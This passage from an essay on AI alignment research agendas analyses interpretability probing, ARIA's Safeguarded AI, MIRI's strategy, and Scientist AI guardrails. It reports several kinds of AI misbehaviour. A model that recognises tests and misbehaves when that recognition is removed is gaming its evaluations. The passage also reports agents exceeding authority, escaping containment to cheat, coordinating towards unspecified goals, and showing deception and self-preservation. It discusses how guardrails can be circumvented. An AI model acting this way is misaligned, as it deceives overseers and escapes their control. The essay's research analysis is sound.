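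A further comparison suggested that this happened partly because the sparse autoencoder discarded information that mattered mainly in new situations, the ones safety researchers worry about most. A sparse autoencoder can rebuild the network's activity from its features, but it loses some information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activity, its score fell by 0.0018 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, about 27 times as much.

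Smith and colleagues first looked for a fault in their set-up. The autoencoders had not been trained on conversations with the model, so they may have lacked features specific to chat. The team retrained some from scratch on conversations and adapted others. Both changes helped, but adapting the autoencoders closed only about half the gap. This was a partly successful rescue, and a proper one in Lakatos's sense, because the team predicted an improvement that might not have appeared.

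The features did help the team find mistakes in the data. One of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions. Correcting this helped the linear probe too, so the final comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found such flaws with simpler methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, two of them described their results as "substantially more negative" than in an earlier version. Their work is not fully independent confirmation of the Google DeepMind team's findings, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads that team, worked on both studies.

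The team then cut back its research on improving sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool. It said it might resume this work if it found an especially important and tractable direction, or if others made significant progress on the main faults.

Researchers disagreed about which assumption to blame, as Duhem would have predicted. Smith and colleagues suggested that harmful intent might not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, or that the autoencoders might have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. They were also no longer sure that even a perfect autoencoder should have won. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thought it might well not have. He thought the result showed a limit of interpretability in general, in a setting where he had seen little reason to expect it to help. Nanda replied that he had changed his mind because of several failed applications,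 a growing list of technical faults and the shortage of convincing successes, not because of this experiment alone.

Nanda's answer is persuasive about autoencoders, but Marks pointed out that some of the same evidence counts against the wider agenda. When a method that isn't designed to help people understand a network beats one that is, people have less reason to think that understanding is necessary.

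The team went further in December 2025, when Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a move away from trying to almost completely reverse-engineer networks. Under the new approach, researchers should start each project from a problem that matters for AGI safety, try the simplest methods first, and measure progress on a "proxy task", a smaller problem they can study in current models. In hindsight, the team judged that it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 by measuring how accurately autoencoders reconstructed a network's activity, because nobody could say what a given level of accuracy was useful for.

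Its main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour in existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. Researchers compared a single pair of prompts to find a pattern of activity associated with that recognition. When they subtracted the pattern, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, despite years of work on them.

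The earlier decision to cut back on autoencoders changed only the protective belt, but the December decision changed part of the core. The team now treats near-complete understanding as "one bet among several" rather than as its aim, and says the broader programme is not really mechanistic interpretability, the field's name for reverse-engineering networks. It kept a weaker premise, that people can learn enough from a network's internals to be useful. Although a critic could call this exception-barring, the weaker premise now faces harder tests, since each project has to compete with methods that don't look inside the network.

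The usual objection to the new programme is that it will reward whatever wins on the chosen tasks. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 forum post, argues that work which improves understanding will lose out. A critic commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to explain in advance how their theories would be useful within ten years. Google DeepMind replies that a task can itself test understanding, for example by asking researchers to discover a goal hidden in a model. This reply is convincing only where people already know what question to ask, so it is weak for discoveries like Darwin's.

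Later evidence has not strengthened the case for sparse autoencoders. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built an artificial test case with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. The Google DeepMind team has continued its broader programme, and Joshua Engels and others published its fourth informal research update in 2026.

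### Safeguarded AI

The Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds risky research, began with an unusually explicit list of premises. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed "gatekeepers", AI systems that would check another AI system's behaviour before and during its use. People and AI would together write a mathematical model of, say, an electricity grid, and a specification of what counts as safe. The system controlling the grid would then need a proof that it was very unlikely to violate the specification.

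Dalrymple organised the programme around three objections that it would try to refute:

1. Nobody can specify formally what it means for a system to be safe in the real world.
2. Even with a specification, training a system that provably meets it would not be economically competitive.
3. Even with such a system, nobody would use it, because ordinary AI would be easier to adopt.

He also explained how success would reduce the danger from AI. If people think the safe route would take 30 years of research and earn only 3% as much along the way as unconstrained AI, no country has a reason to wait for it. If a successful programme led them to expect something more like 13 years and 6%, he argued, countries could rationally agree to take the safe route together.

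ARIA planned to give the machine-learning part of the work to one large team. Its *TA2 Phase 2 Programme Solicitation Call* (2025) set a 1 October application deadline, with work to run from 2026 to the end of 2027, but ARIA cancelled the competition before choosing a winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary commercial progress would soon supply many of the abilities ARIA had meant to pay for.

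The programme director had concluded that ARIA would probably select no team, but it hadn't occurred to him that he could stop the process so late until the agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" ARIA deserves credit for publishing this. The episode suggests that a programme director can lose confidence in a plan and still keep carrying it out because nobody has mentioned stopping.

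By May 2026 the programme had a new director, Nora Ammann, and a new thesis. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA moved the £18 million for machine learning into open-source tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also reports that ARIA now thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely, so the programme aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

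The cancellation changed the agenda's protective belt, Lakatos's term for the assumptions that can be revised without giving up the core. ARIA had assumed that it would need to train specialised AI systems, and it dropped that assumption because models were improving faster than expected, not because an experiment had failed. It kept the premise that people can specify safety formally and have AI prove that a system meets the specification. Lakatos's categories fit this case badly, since an agenda can lose its reason for a piece of work without degenerating.

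The second change was closer to the programme's core. In November 2025 ARIA said its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged. But the original vision included a consensus that powerful AI should be used only through gatekeepers. Without that consensus, the programme no longer has its original answer to countries and companies that prefer to use AI without a gatekeeper. Verified software would still be valuable, and ARIA announced the change openly. Even so, a reader who saw only the first announcement would have underestimated how much ARIA was about to drop.

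Some apparent retreats in the documents are harmless. The 2024 thesis looked for applications worth billions of pounds, and the 2026 thesis looks for hundreds of millions a year, but the first figure is a total over many years, so the two may be much the same. A more substantial revision came earlier, in 2024, when ARIA widened the machine-learning work to include estimates of risk that become correct only in the long run, as well as strict limits on risk, which allowed more approaches but promised less.

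### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, changed more than either of the others. For most of its first two decades, it looked for a mathematical theory of how a highly capable agent would reason and how people could give such an agent goals they could trust. It assumed that superhuman AI would be catastrophic by default, that making it safe would require deep theoretical understanding, and that a small group of researchers had a reasonable chance of developing that understanding in time.

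In 2018 MIRI announced new lines of research and said it would keep most of the results private, partly to avoid speeding up dangerous AI. In late 2020 it reported that this effort had largely failed, meaning that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had enough hope in it to keep it as the main focus. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by MIRI's chief executive Malo Bourgon, put policy first, public communication second and research third. The policy aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Bourgon wrote that technical alignment research was unlikely to succeed in time unless policy gave it longer. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book makes the same case to the public.

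MIRI stopped believing that researchers could finish in time, but it kept its premises about the danger and the need for deep understanding. The premise it dropped was part of the technical agenda's hard core, because nobody would work on a theory to make AI safe if they were sure it would arrive too late. The agenda therefore nearly ended, although MIRI survived and found other work.

In 2020, MIRI admitted that its research had failed. Its leaders took the failure as a sign that the problem is extremely hard, but it could equally be a sign that they had chosen the wrong methods. Both explanations predict failure, so the result does little to decide between them. Outsiders could not examine the work to judge for themselves because it was private. Lakatos would probably have approved of the admission, but publishing the failed work would have left a much better public record.

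The critic who invoked Newton and Darwin under the Google DeepMind post also said that MIRI had at least aimed at a fundamental understanding of intelligence. He disagreed with Yudkowsky's view that this aim is no longer plausible. If he is right, alignment has a version of Feyerabend's first problem that funders did not cause. An agenda can end because its founders lose hope, and younger researchers may never learn what it was trying to do.

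### Exit conditions

A lead can make these decisions less dependent on mood, or on a chance question from a colleague, by writing exit conditions before the results come in. An exit condition specifies an observation, a date and an action. For example, a lead might write, "If by 1 December 2027 our method has not beaten the best simple alternative on any of three tasks chosen by a sceptic, we will halve the team."

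People can stop spending on an idea without declaring it false, so a condition for stopping work on an agenda can be a limit on spending. It need not name an observation that would refute the agenda's core. Lakatos argued convincingly that Newtonians could not name such an observation, but a Newtonian could still have said how many expensive telescopes to build before trying something else.

A condition for abandoning an agenda can easily be too strict. Suppose an agenda is abandoned if its method loses on every task, and the method has a 40% chance of winning on each task if the core assumptions are true and a 5% chance if they are false. With three independent tasks, the condition would cut a sound agenda 0.6³ ≈ 22% of the time and an unsound one 0.95³ ≈ 86% of the time. With six tasks, it would cut them 5% and 74% of the time. Doubling the number of tasks therefore prevents more than three-quarters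 of the wrongful cuts, but it also lets somewhat more unsound agendas continue.

The deadline should fit the size of the commitment. Google DeepMind's team tries to limit open-ended exploration to two weeks. Researchers then look for a task that could validate their findings, and move on if there isn't one. That limit is about right for a side project but would have ended nearly every worthwhile agenda. Christiano estimated that ARC could discover within 6 to 12 months that its agenda had failed, which is a more realistic timescale, at least for work with clear mathematical targets.

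Some conditions should cover good news. ARIA could have written in 2024 that it would cancel the machine-learning work if commercial models reached a stated level of ability at proof and modelling. It could also have checked each year whether governments' expectations were moving towards Dalrymple's figures of 13 years and 6%.

Researchers who stop an agenda also need a condition for restarting it. The Google DeepMind team's condition, significant progress on the main faults of autoencoders, is sensible but vague. A more specific condition might be that an autoencoder's features perform as well as a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts in two tasks chosen by someone outside the team.

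### A log of predictions and rescues

Exit conditions work only if people remember what they predicted, so it helps to keep a dated log. The log needs one line for each prediction, result and repair, and should note whether the repair changed the belt or the core. The table reconstructs such a log for the autoencoder case from published research.

| Date | Prediction or decision | Result | What the team revised |
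|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Implicit: autoencoders that rebuild activity more accurately will be more useful. | Accuracy improved, but nobody knew how much was enough. | Nothing |
| 2025 | A detector with a few features will beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. | It did worse. | Training data (belt) |
| 2025 | Rescue: autoencoders adapted to chat will do better. | They closed about half the gap. | Priority of autoencoders (belt) |
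| 2025 | Rescue: even a perfect autoencoder might have lost this test. | Untested. Marks preferred tests in which people use their understanding to select or exclude features. | Confidence in the original prediction (belt) |
| December 2025 | Work on practical tasks will achieve more than attempts at near-complete understanding. | Too early to say | Main aim (core) |
| February 2026 | Condition for return: significant progress on the main faults | No sign of it in the artificial case that Korznikov and colleagues built | Nothing |

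The problem in the first line lost the most time. The team spent much of 2024 on a measure that could improve indefinitely without confirming or refuting anything it cared about. The team would have noticed sooner if someone had been required to fill in the "result" column every quarter.

The first defence is stronger than the second because the team tested it. The second may be correct, but the team thought of it only after the poor result, and it dismisses a test that the team would have counted in autoencoders' favour if they had done well. Whoever keeps the log should leave the entry for the second defence open until somebody runs the kind of test Marks described.

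A log reconstructed afterwards lacks the most useful column, the probability that the team and a sceptic each gave to a prediction beforehand. Smith and colleagues wrote that even coming close to the linear probe would have been a good sign, provided the autoencoder worked differently. There is no reason to doubt them, but a dated entry would have let readers check that they held this view before seeing the results.

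### Outside review and smaller budgets

People who have spent years on an agenda shouldn't be the only ones to read its log. Lakatos's jury is a reasonable model. A panel could include somebody from a rival agenda, somebody who has used the team's results and somebody with no stake in alignment. Each member should reach a verdict before the panel discusses the case, and the team should be able to appeal by pointing to a log entry that the panel misread. If the work is too dangerous to publish, as MIRI thought some of its research was, a few reviewers can read it in confidence.

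Review is unreliable, so a funder should respond to one bad verdict by cutting an agenda's budget rather than closing it. Suppose again that 25 of 100 agendas are degenerating and that a reviewer is right 77% of the time. If the funder closes each agenda after one bad verdict, it closes 19 degenerating ones and 17 healthy ones. If it first cuts the budget, and closes the agenda only if a second reviewer agrees a year later, it closes about 15 degenerating ones and 4 healthy ones. This reduces wrongful closures by more than three-quarters, but the funder keeps paying, at a lower rate, for a few agendas that should have closed.

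The calculation assumes that the second verdict is independent of the first. A new reviewer who reads the same papers and shares the field's current enthusiasms will mostly repeat the first reviewer's mistakes. The reduced budget should therefore pay for new evidence, ideally from the test that the team and its critics agree would matter most.

A reduced team can't simply do the old work more slowly. By Kitcher's formula for critical mass, an agenda that could use 12 researchers but keeps 3 has about 16% of the chance of success it would have with all 12. Three researchers can run a decisive test and preserve the skills the agenda would need if it recovered, but they can't make steady progress across the whole agenda. A funder that wants steady progress should restore the team or let the researchers move to work where they would be more useful.

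A team that closes an alignment agenda should deposit its data, code, trained models and log where others can use them, so that anyone who later suspects the verdict was wrong can check. This takes very little time and money compared with the research. Flynn could overturn the verdict on environmental explanations because armies and schools in many countries had kept old test scores, mostly for reasons unrelated to the dispute.

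## Non-autonomy as a fixed premise

Non-autonomy is the premise that AI systems should not set their own goals or act for long periods without human direction. Some researchers treat it as beyond question, while the largest AI companies sell systems that work alone for hours. A research lead deciding whether to treat it as fixed should first separate three ideas that people describe in similar words.

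### Three versions

The most demanding idea is that training should produce an AI system with no goals of its own. A program that gives the same estimate of the chance of rain whether or not the estimate will please anyone meets this condition. A chatbot that flatters people because training rewarded it for pleasing them fails it, even if the chatbot only talks.

A different idea is that no system should act for long without supervision, which concerns how people use a system, whatever is inside it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A company could sell the same model to one user who approves each payment and another who only observes.

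The most permissive idea is that autonomy is acceptable as long as it isn't full. Its supporters disagree about where full autonomy begins.

A system without goals could run unattended for a month, and a system with strange goals could work under somebody who checks every step, so evidence about one idea may be irrelevant to another. All three are usually requirements, but a ban on goals also depends on a factual claim, because it is worth adopting only if people can build a useful system without them.

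### Where full autonomy begins

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) classifies systems by how much control the AI model has over how a program runs.

| What the model decides | Their name for it | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the program runs | Simple processor | Everything |
| Which of several set paths the program takes | Router | What happens on each path |
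| Which tool to run, and with what input | Tool call | Which functions the program performs |
| Which steps to take and when to stop | Multi-step agent | Which functions exist |
| What new code to write and run | Fully autonomous agent | Nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues considered 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and security, and asked how the risks and benefits change with each level of autonomy. They concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control. An error can do more harm when an agent bases its next ten steps on it than when it affects only a single answer. At the first four levels, developers control which code the agent can run, so they can stop it from contacting outsiders, for example. An agent that writes its own code could cause unforeseen security breaches. Mitchell and colleagues therefore prefer semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control.

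They also cite a 1980 false alarm in which computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the mistake by comparing separate warning systems. The incident is a strong argument for having a person check before anyone takes an irreversible step, but it has little to do with whether a program should write code.

Mitchell and colleagues answer two opposing views. Some people don't distinguish between levels of agent, and Mitchell and colleagues reply that the distinction isolates the most dangerous level. Others think fully autonomous systems would help explain human intelligence, correct human errors or solve problems such as hunger. To them, they reply that people should keep some control even over artificial general intelligence. This restates their position without showing that less autonomous systems could provide the same benefits.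 They find no clear benefit in full autonomy, yet they also say that an agent can give more help as its level rises.

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) defines full autonomy differently from Mitchell and colleagues. It uses an older three-level scale, on which a system achieves objectives set by people at the first level, adapts to changes in its environment at the second, and develops its own objectives at the third. Full autonomy means the third level without "responsible human oversight". A programming agent that writes and runs code for an assigned task is fully autonomous in Mitchell and colleagues' table, but not by this definition.

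Adewumi and colleagues give twelve arguments. The most serious is that a system able to replace its objectives might adopt one that endangers humanity. Seven concern misaligned values, including bias learned from human data, evasion of control, cheating for reward and written reasoning that omits what led to an answer. The last four concern security, job losses, blind trust and a rise in reported AI incidents from under 100 to over 600 after February 2023.

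The incident count is weak evidence because it comes from media reports about AI of every kind, and it rose soon after ChatGPT gave millions of people something new to report. Job losses don't depend on AI setting its own objectives. Even the argument about human survival doesn't depend on the third level, because Adewumi and colleagues say that second-level weapons without oversight would be enough of a threat. If so, the danger comes from the lack of oversight.

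They also reply to six counterarguments, including the claim that removing people would speed up progress. They answer that people would then have no meaningful part in it. Others propose making AI friendly from the start, but they reply that developers already try to, using methods that have produced flattery and cheating. They welcome company safety protocols but say these guarantee nothing. They accept that agents might cooperate with people, but say an agent that can change its goals might stop.

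The other two counterarguments are philosophical. One, based on Kant, is that a truly autonomous being must be ethical. Adewumi and colleagues reply that people are autonomous and often behave badly. The other is that full autonomy is impossible, because no rational system would change its final goal. They answer that the ability to reconsider one's goals is a mark of intelligence, and that recent models have already departed from the goals people gave them.

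These replies show that the alternatives to oversight might fail, but so might oversight. Adewumi and colleagues leave developers to decide what counts as responsible oversight in each case, which makes the requirement hard to test. They also reject any time limit on their position, since some of the arguments will never expire. But many of the problems they list come from current training methods and might go away. A lead could reasonably keep the requirement while setting a date to review it.

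### How Scientist AI would work

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, wants to build AI without goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI as an alternative to agents. They argued from the precautionary principle that when a possible catastrophe is extremely severe and nobody knows how likely it is, people should look for a safer route before taking the risk.

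The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the observations, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Both account for uncertainty, so if two theories fit the data equally well, the answer should reflect both. The design has three intended uses: helping scientists with research, checking the actions of AI agents as a guardrail, and helping people build more capable AI safely.

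Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to pursue the idea. In *Introducing LawZero*, he questioned whether he and other AI researchers should keep using human intelligence, including its agency, as their model. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) later gave a more detailed design, which works in four steps.

1. Software labels the training data. Direct measurements, proofs and the results of running code count as facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a record that a particular person said something. A web page claiming that garlic cures colds becomes "this site claimed that garlic cures colds".
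2. Training produces a Predictor, which takes a statement and estimates the probability that it is true. To explain why people made a claim, it has to consider whether the claim is true, among other possibilities. In this way it can learn from human writing without learning to imitate it.
3. For harder questions, an Explainer suggests further statements that might bear on the answer, and the Predictor estimates how likely they are.
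4. Ordinary code, called the scaffold, decides whether to release the answer.

The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior. For a statement y, some background x and a dataset D, it should come as close as possible to

Q(y | x) = P(y | x, D).

Here P is the prior. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for questions of any size, so a neural network has to approximate it.

In a simplified example, someone asks whether a drug prevents strokes, and the Explainer contributes the statement "the drug lowers blood pressure". The Predictor gives that statement a probability of 0.8. It estimates that the drug has a 0.6 chance of preventing strokes if the statement is true and a 0.1 chance if it is false. The probability that the drug prevents strokes is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the user can see the reasoning as well as the number.

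Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks the Predictor how likely some specified harm H is with the answer and without it. It withholds the answer if

logit Q(H | answer released) − logit Q(H | answer withheld) ≥ α,

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) and α is a threshold that people choose. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, somebody asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor thinks there is a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that saying so would cause harm, so the scaffold gives no answer. If the chance of harm without an answer were 5%, releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by about eight, a difference of 2.1 on this scale.

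The same check could apply to an agent's actions. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent proposing to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates the consequences, and other code compares them with safety limits before allowing the installation. *AI Safety* also recommends controls that are partly independent of the Predictor. This is sensible, because if the Predictor were the only check, nothing else could catch its mistakes.

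### What keeps a predictor from wanting things

One objection is that a very good predictor might learn to influence the world. LawZero itself gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his team will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. An AI system might also try to acquire more computers or make people more predictable, because both would improve its score.

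Bengio and colleagues reply in the 2026 paper with a rule they call consequence-invariance. It allows training to reward the Predictor for fitting a fixed set of data, but never for what happens after someone uses its answers. Making people more predictable would not increase the Predictor's reward, because the people in its training data have already acted.

They use a toy model to show what this rules out. A number moves one step left or right at a time. Within certain limits, whatever probability the Predictor announces for a step to the right becomes the true probability, so many different forecasts would be accurate and a Predictor with a goal could use them to steer. Let b(z) be how far its forecast favours a step to the right when the number is at z. If nothing in the data distinguishes left from right, a consequence-invariant Predictor must satisfy

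b(−z) = −b(z).

A perfectly invariant Predictor cannot pull the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull just as hard towards −5. But it could pull the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image, so it could still steer towards some outcomes. A half-trained network also won't be perfectly invariant. For both reasons, Bengio and colleagues apply the condition to the training process instead.

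A Predictor could also acquire a goal by accident. Bengio and colleagues' main theorem limits the chance of this. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set amount over the whole period of use. They then sort all possible Predictors into bands according to how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C the most by which training can multiply that share. Then

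P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

The proof takes only a few lines, and the hard part is showing that C and R are small. The paper's example for R is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The example assumes that seriously harming 100 users requires 100 wrong safety judgements about each user, and that 1% of the Predictors in a band would make any particular one of these errors. If the errors were independent, the share of Predictors that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

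This figure depends entirely on the errors being independent, which the theorem doesn't assume. Bengio and colleagues offer the figure only to give a sense of scale. If a single blind spot, such as a failure to recognise slow manipulation, caused all the errors, the share would be about 1%. Neural networks learn general patterns, so one blind spot seems much more likely than 10,000 separate accidents. Training has to include questions about harm, which should expose a broad blind spot but might miss one that concerned only rare situations.

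The guardrail has a similar weakness, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. It checks one answer at a time, and many individually acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk. If each answer raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and the increases added together, 50 answers would raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to about 13%. This is a reason to limit unsupervised action even for a system that has no goals.

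The theorem also measures danger by the ideal answers rather than by what happens. If the data contain no evidence of a hazard, the ideal answers won't reflect it, and a Predictor that causes a disaster will count as safe under the theorem. The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the Predictor.

Bengio and colleagues say how someone could refute their claim about R. Researchers could train many Predictors and search each band for dangerous ones. Finding many would show that R is not small, but finding none wouldn't prove that it is. Few alignment agendas state a test this clearly, though nobody can run this one until there are Predictors to search.

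### Core, belt and progress at LawZero

By the removal test, the core of Scientist AI is the claim that training can produce a system that predicts the world very well, including the agents in it, without acquiring goals. The ban on rewarding consequences probably belongs in the core too, since a Predictor trained on its customers' approval would be much like an ordinary chatbot. The labelling method, the Explainer and the guardrail's threshold are in the protective belt, because LawZero could replace any of them and still have the same agenda.

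Scientist AI's core assumptions don't include a ban on agents. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues presented it as an alternative to agents, although they already hoped to use it to check agents. The 2026 safety argument covers only the Predictor, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the organisation is now researching agentic extensions. Any goals are supposed to be in the scaffold, where people can read them. Narrowing the non-autonomy premise in this way is legitimate because LawZero announced the change and explained where agency is allowed. But a funder should not take evidence that the Predictor has no goals as evidence that the finished product has none.

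LawZero has published more theory than experiment. The main experiment on its research page tested whether ordinary language models notice when researchers disturb their internal activity. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could tell which sentence the disturbance affected, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which developers sometimes use in training. A model might therefore be able to tell when it is in training, which matters to anyone who relies on tests. The experiment doesn't show whether a Scientist AI would lack goals.

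The 2026 paper also describes what the labelling software must do but doesn't supply a finished algorithm. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with the guardrail, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). Soltys (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reports that LawZero has received backing worth up to C$300 million.

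It is too early to call the agenda progressive or degenerating. It isn't stagnant in Branahl's sense either, because no outside limit prevents LawZero from training a small Predictor and comparing it with an ordinary model.

The first products will make the ban on rewarding consequences harder to keep. Customers will complain when the guardrail blocks something useful, and an ordinary company would choose the next version partly by counting those complaints. Consequence-invariance forbids choosing between Predictors by what happened after people used them. LawZero can still adjust the threshold, which is in the scaffold, but when choosing a Predictor it will have to ignore information that its competitors routinely use.

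### Tools and agents

People were debating non-autonomous AI long before Scientist AI. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a critique of the organisation that later became MIRI. He argued that developers could build even very powerful AI as a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. A more advanced tool could show people a plan and the reasons for it, and leave the decision to them.

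The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools for two reasons. One is economic, since a tool has to wait for a person while an agent can act at once. The other is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can learn which data to collect, which calculations to run and when to look something up, so it may become better even at prediction.

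Gwern's argument about learning is the harder one for defenders of Scientist AI to answer. LawZero says that accuracy and safety support each other in its design, but an honest Predictor could be less accurate than a rival that chooses its own experiments. Bengio and colleagues replied in 2025 that people could use probabilistic predictions to design experiments without training an agent. For example, a program could calculate which experiment would reduce uncertainty most. This is plausible for a laboratory with a short list of possible experiments, but less convincing for open-ended research, where most of the work is thinking of what to try.

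Users could also turn the Predictor into an agent. Given a goal G, a short program could list possible actions, choose the action a that maximises

Q(G | someone does a),

carry it out and start again. The Predictor still has no goals, but the whole system now pursues G. Bengio and colleagues' answer is that the goal is at least written down where people can inspect it, and that the guardrail can block harmful steps. That is a real advantage over an agent whose goals nobody knows. It fails if somebody steals the Predictor and removes the guardrail, so the Predictor's weights would need as much protection as those of any other powerful model.

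*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises the opposite worry, that if a guardrail were as capable as the agent it checks, it would be unclear why anyone needed the agent. The likely answer is Gwern's, that the agent does work a Predictor would leave to people.

### What agents did in 2026

Mitchell and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that could make purchases on their own. By the end of 2026, Meta and OpenAI were offering personal agents to the public, and OpenAI's could shop through accounts that users connected. Agents also write much of the world's new software and do a growing share of AI research.

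Anyone who predicted that people would be content with tools was wrong, and Gwern's economic argument looks correct. This doesn't refute the requirement that people supervise long tasks, but companies now give up more by following it. A company that insisted on approving every step would lose most of what its agents are good for. The spread of agents provides almost no evidence about whether a capable system without goals is possible, because nobody built these agents to lack goals.

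OpenAI and Anthropic have also disclosed cases in which their agents exceeded their authority. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September 2026, Bengio traces such incidents to training. Models first learn to imitate text by people who had goals. Trial-and-error training then rewards them for finding right answers, completing tasks and pleasing raters. He thinks the misbehaviour could become more severe as models improve, unless developers change how they train them.

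The incidents strengthen the case for supervision, but they are more ambiguous evidence that agents develop their own goals. Bengio describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks, and agents that coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. An agent that cheats may have no goal beyond finishing its task. It would then not be fully autonomous on Adewumi and colleagues' scale, so a ban on systems that develop their own objectives would not have prevented the incident, though closer supervision might have. The coordinated agents are better evidence that training can produce goals nobody asked for.

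Bengio offers his explanation as a set of hypotheses, and he already knew about the incidents when he wrote it. He and his colleagues did warn about deception and self-preservation in 2025, but other researchers had already observed both in experiments, so the warning hardly counts as a new prediction. A more informative test would compare his explanation with the simpler one that developers gave their agents too much access and unclear instructions. If the simpler explanation is sufficient, tighter permissions should end the misbehaviour. If Bengio is right, models that learn by imitation and reward should keep finding ways around the permissions, and an equally capable Predictor should not.

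The incidents also expose a problem with the definition of full autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues' table puts every agent that writes and runs new code at the top level, but elsewhere they add "beyond predefined constraints". Under the second definition, a programming agent in a sealed test environment is within its constraints until it gets out, so people may learn that it was fully autonomous only after it has escaped, which is too late to apply a rule about what to build.

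### When to hold it fixed

A research lead should insist on "no goals of its own" for systems whose job is to check other systems. A guardrail with its own goals might ignore a harmful action or cooperate with the agent it is supposed to stop. The requirement is also less limiting here than elsewhere, since a guardrail only has to estimate risks. The lead should keep it fixed while LawZero and others find out whether they can meet it, and should not relax it because some ordinary chatbot is currently better at spotting attacks. A company that needs protection today can use the chatbot, as long as it doesn't claim that the chatbot has no goals of its own.

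The whole field would also be wrong to assume that advanced AI will lack goals, since most of the AI in use already consists of agents. But a funder has a good reason to support some work on Scientist AI, even if the approach will probably fail. Unlike the other six techniques that Dung and Mai compared, it doesn't depend on good behaviour in training generalising safely, and LawZero now has the public funding they thought such work might need.

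Supervision should be a fixed requirement for actions that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights or changing the software that monitors the agent. Exceptions for these actions need the strongest justification. When an agent is rewriting a disposable copy of a program, it makes more sense to let it work and check the result. A company could use Feng and colleagues' levels to write this down, with an approver for the first kind of task and an observer for the second.

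Both published forms of "no full autonomy" are too vague to serve as a fixed premise. A usable version would specify which permissions an agent may never have and who can stop it, so that people could check both before release.

Agendas built on non-autonomy would be degenerating if their supporters kept redefining "agent" to exclude each new system. Suppose someone says in 2025 that nobody should build an agent that writes and runs its own code. When every software company uses one, he says such agents aren't autonomous because they run in a sealed environment. When one escapes, he says a person could still have switched it off. When it turns out that nobody was watching, he blames irresponsible oversight. He never has to admit that anyone has broken the rule, but by the end the rule no longer forbids anything a company wants to do. A research lead can prevent this by recording a dated definition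 and classifying each new system under it before anyone knows how the system behaves.

LawZero could degenerate by blaming the scaffold for every failure. If a product based on Scientist AI does harm, the scaffold may well be at fault. LawZero should then be able to repair the scaffold, keep the same Predictor, and predict that the harm will stop. It would be a bad sign if the repairs kept failing, or if LawZero replied that the Predictor was safe by definition because it had matched the ideal answers.

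LawZero could set an exit condition timed to its planned products. It could promise to compare a small Predictor, by the end of 2028, with an ordinary language model of similar size and training cost, using attacks and questions chosen by a sceptic. If the Predictor is no more honest, or is so much less accurate that nobody would use it as a guardrail, LawZero should cut the programme back to whatever experiment could explain why. If the Predictor passes both tests, supporters of Scientist AI will have their first confirmed prediction that most of their rivals would not have made.

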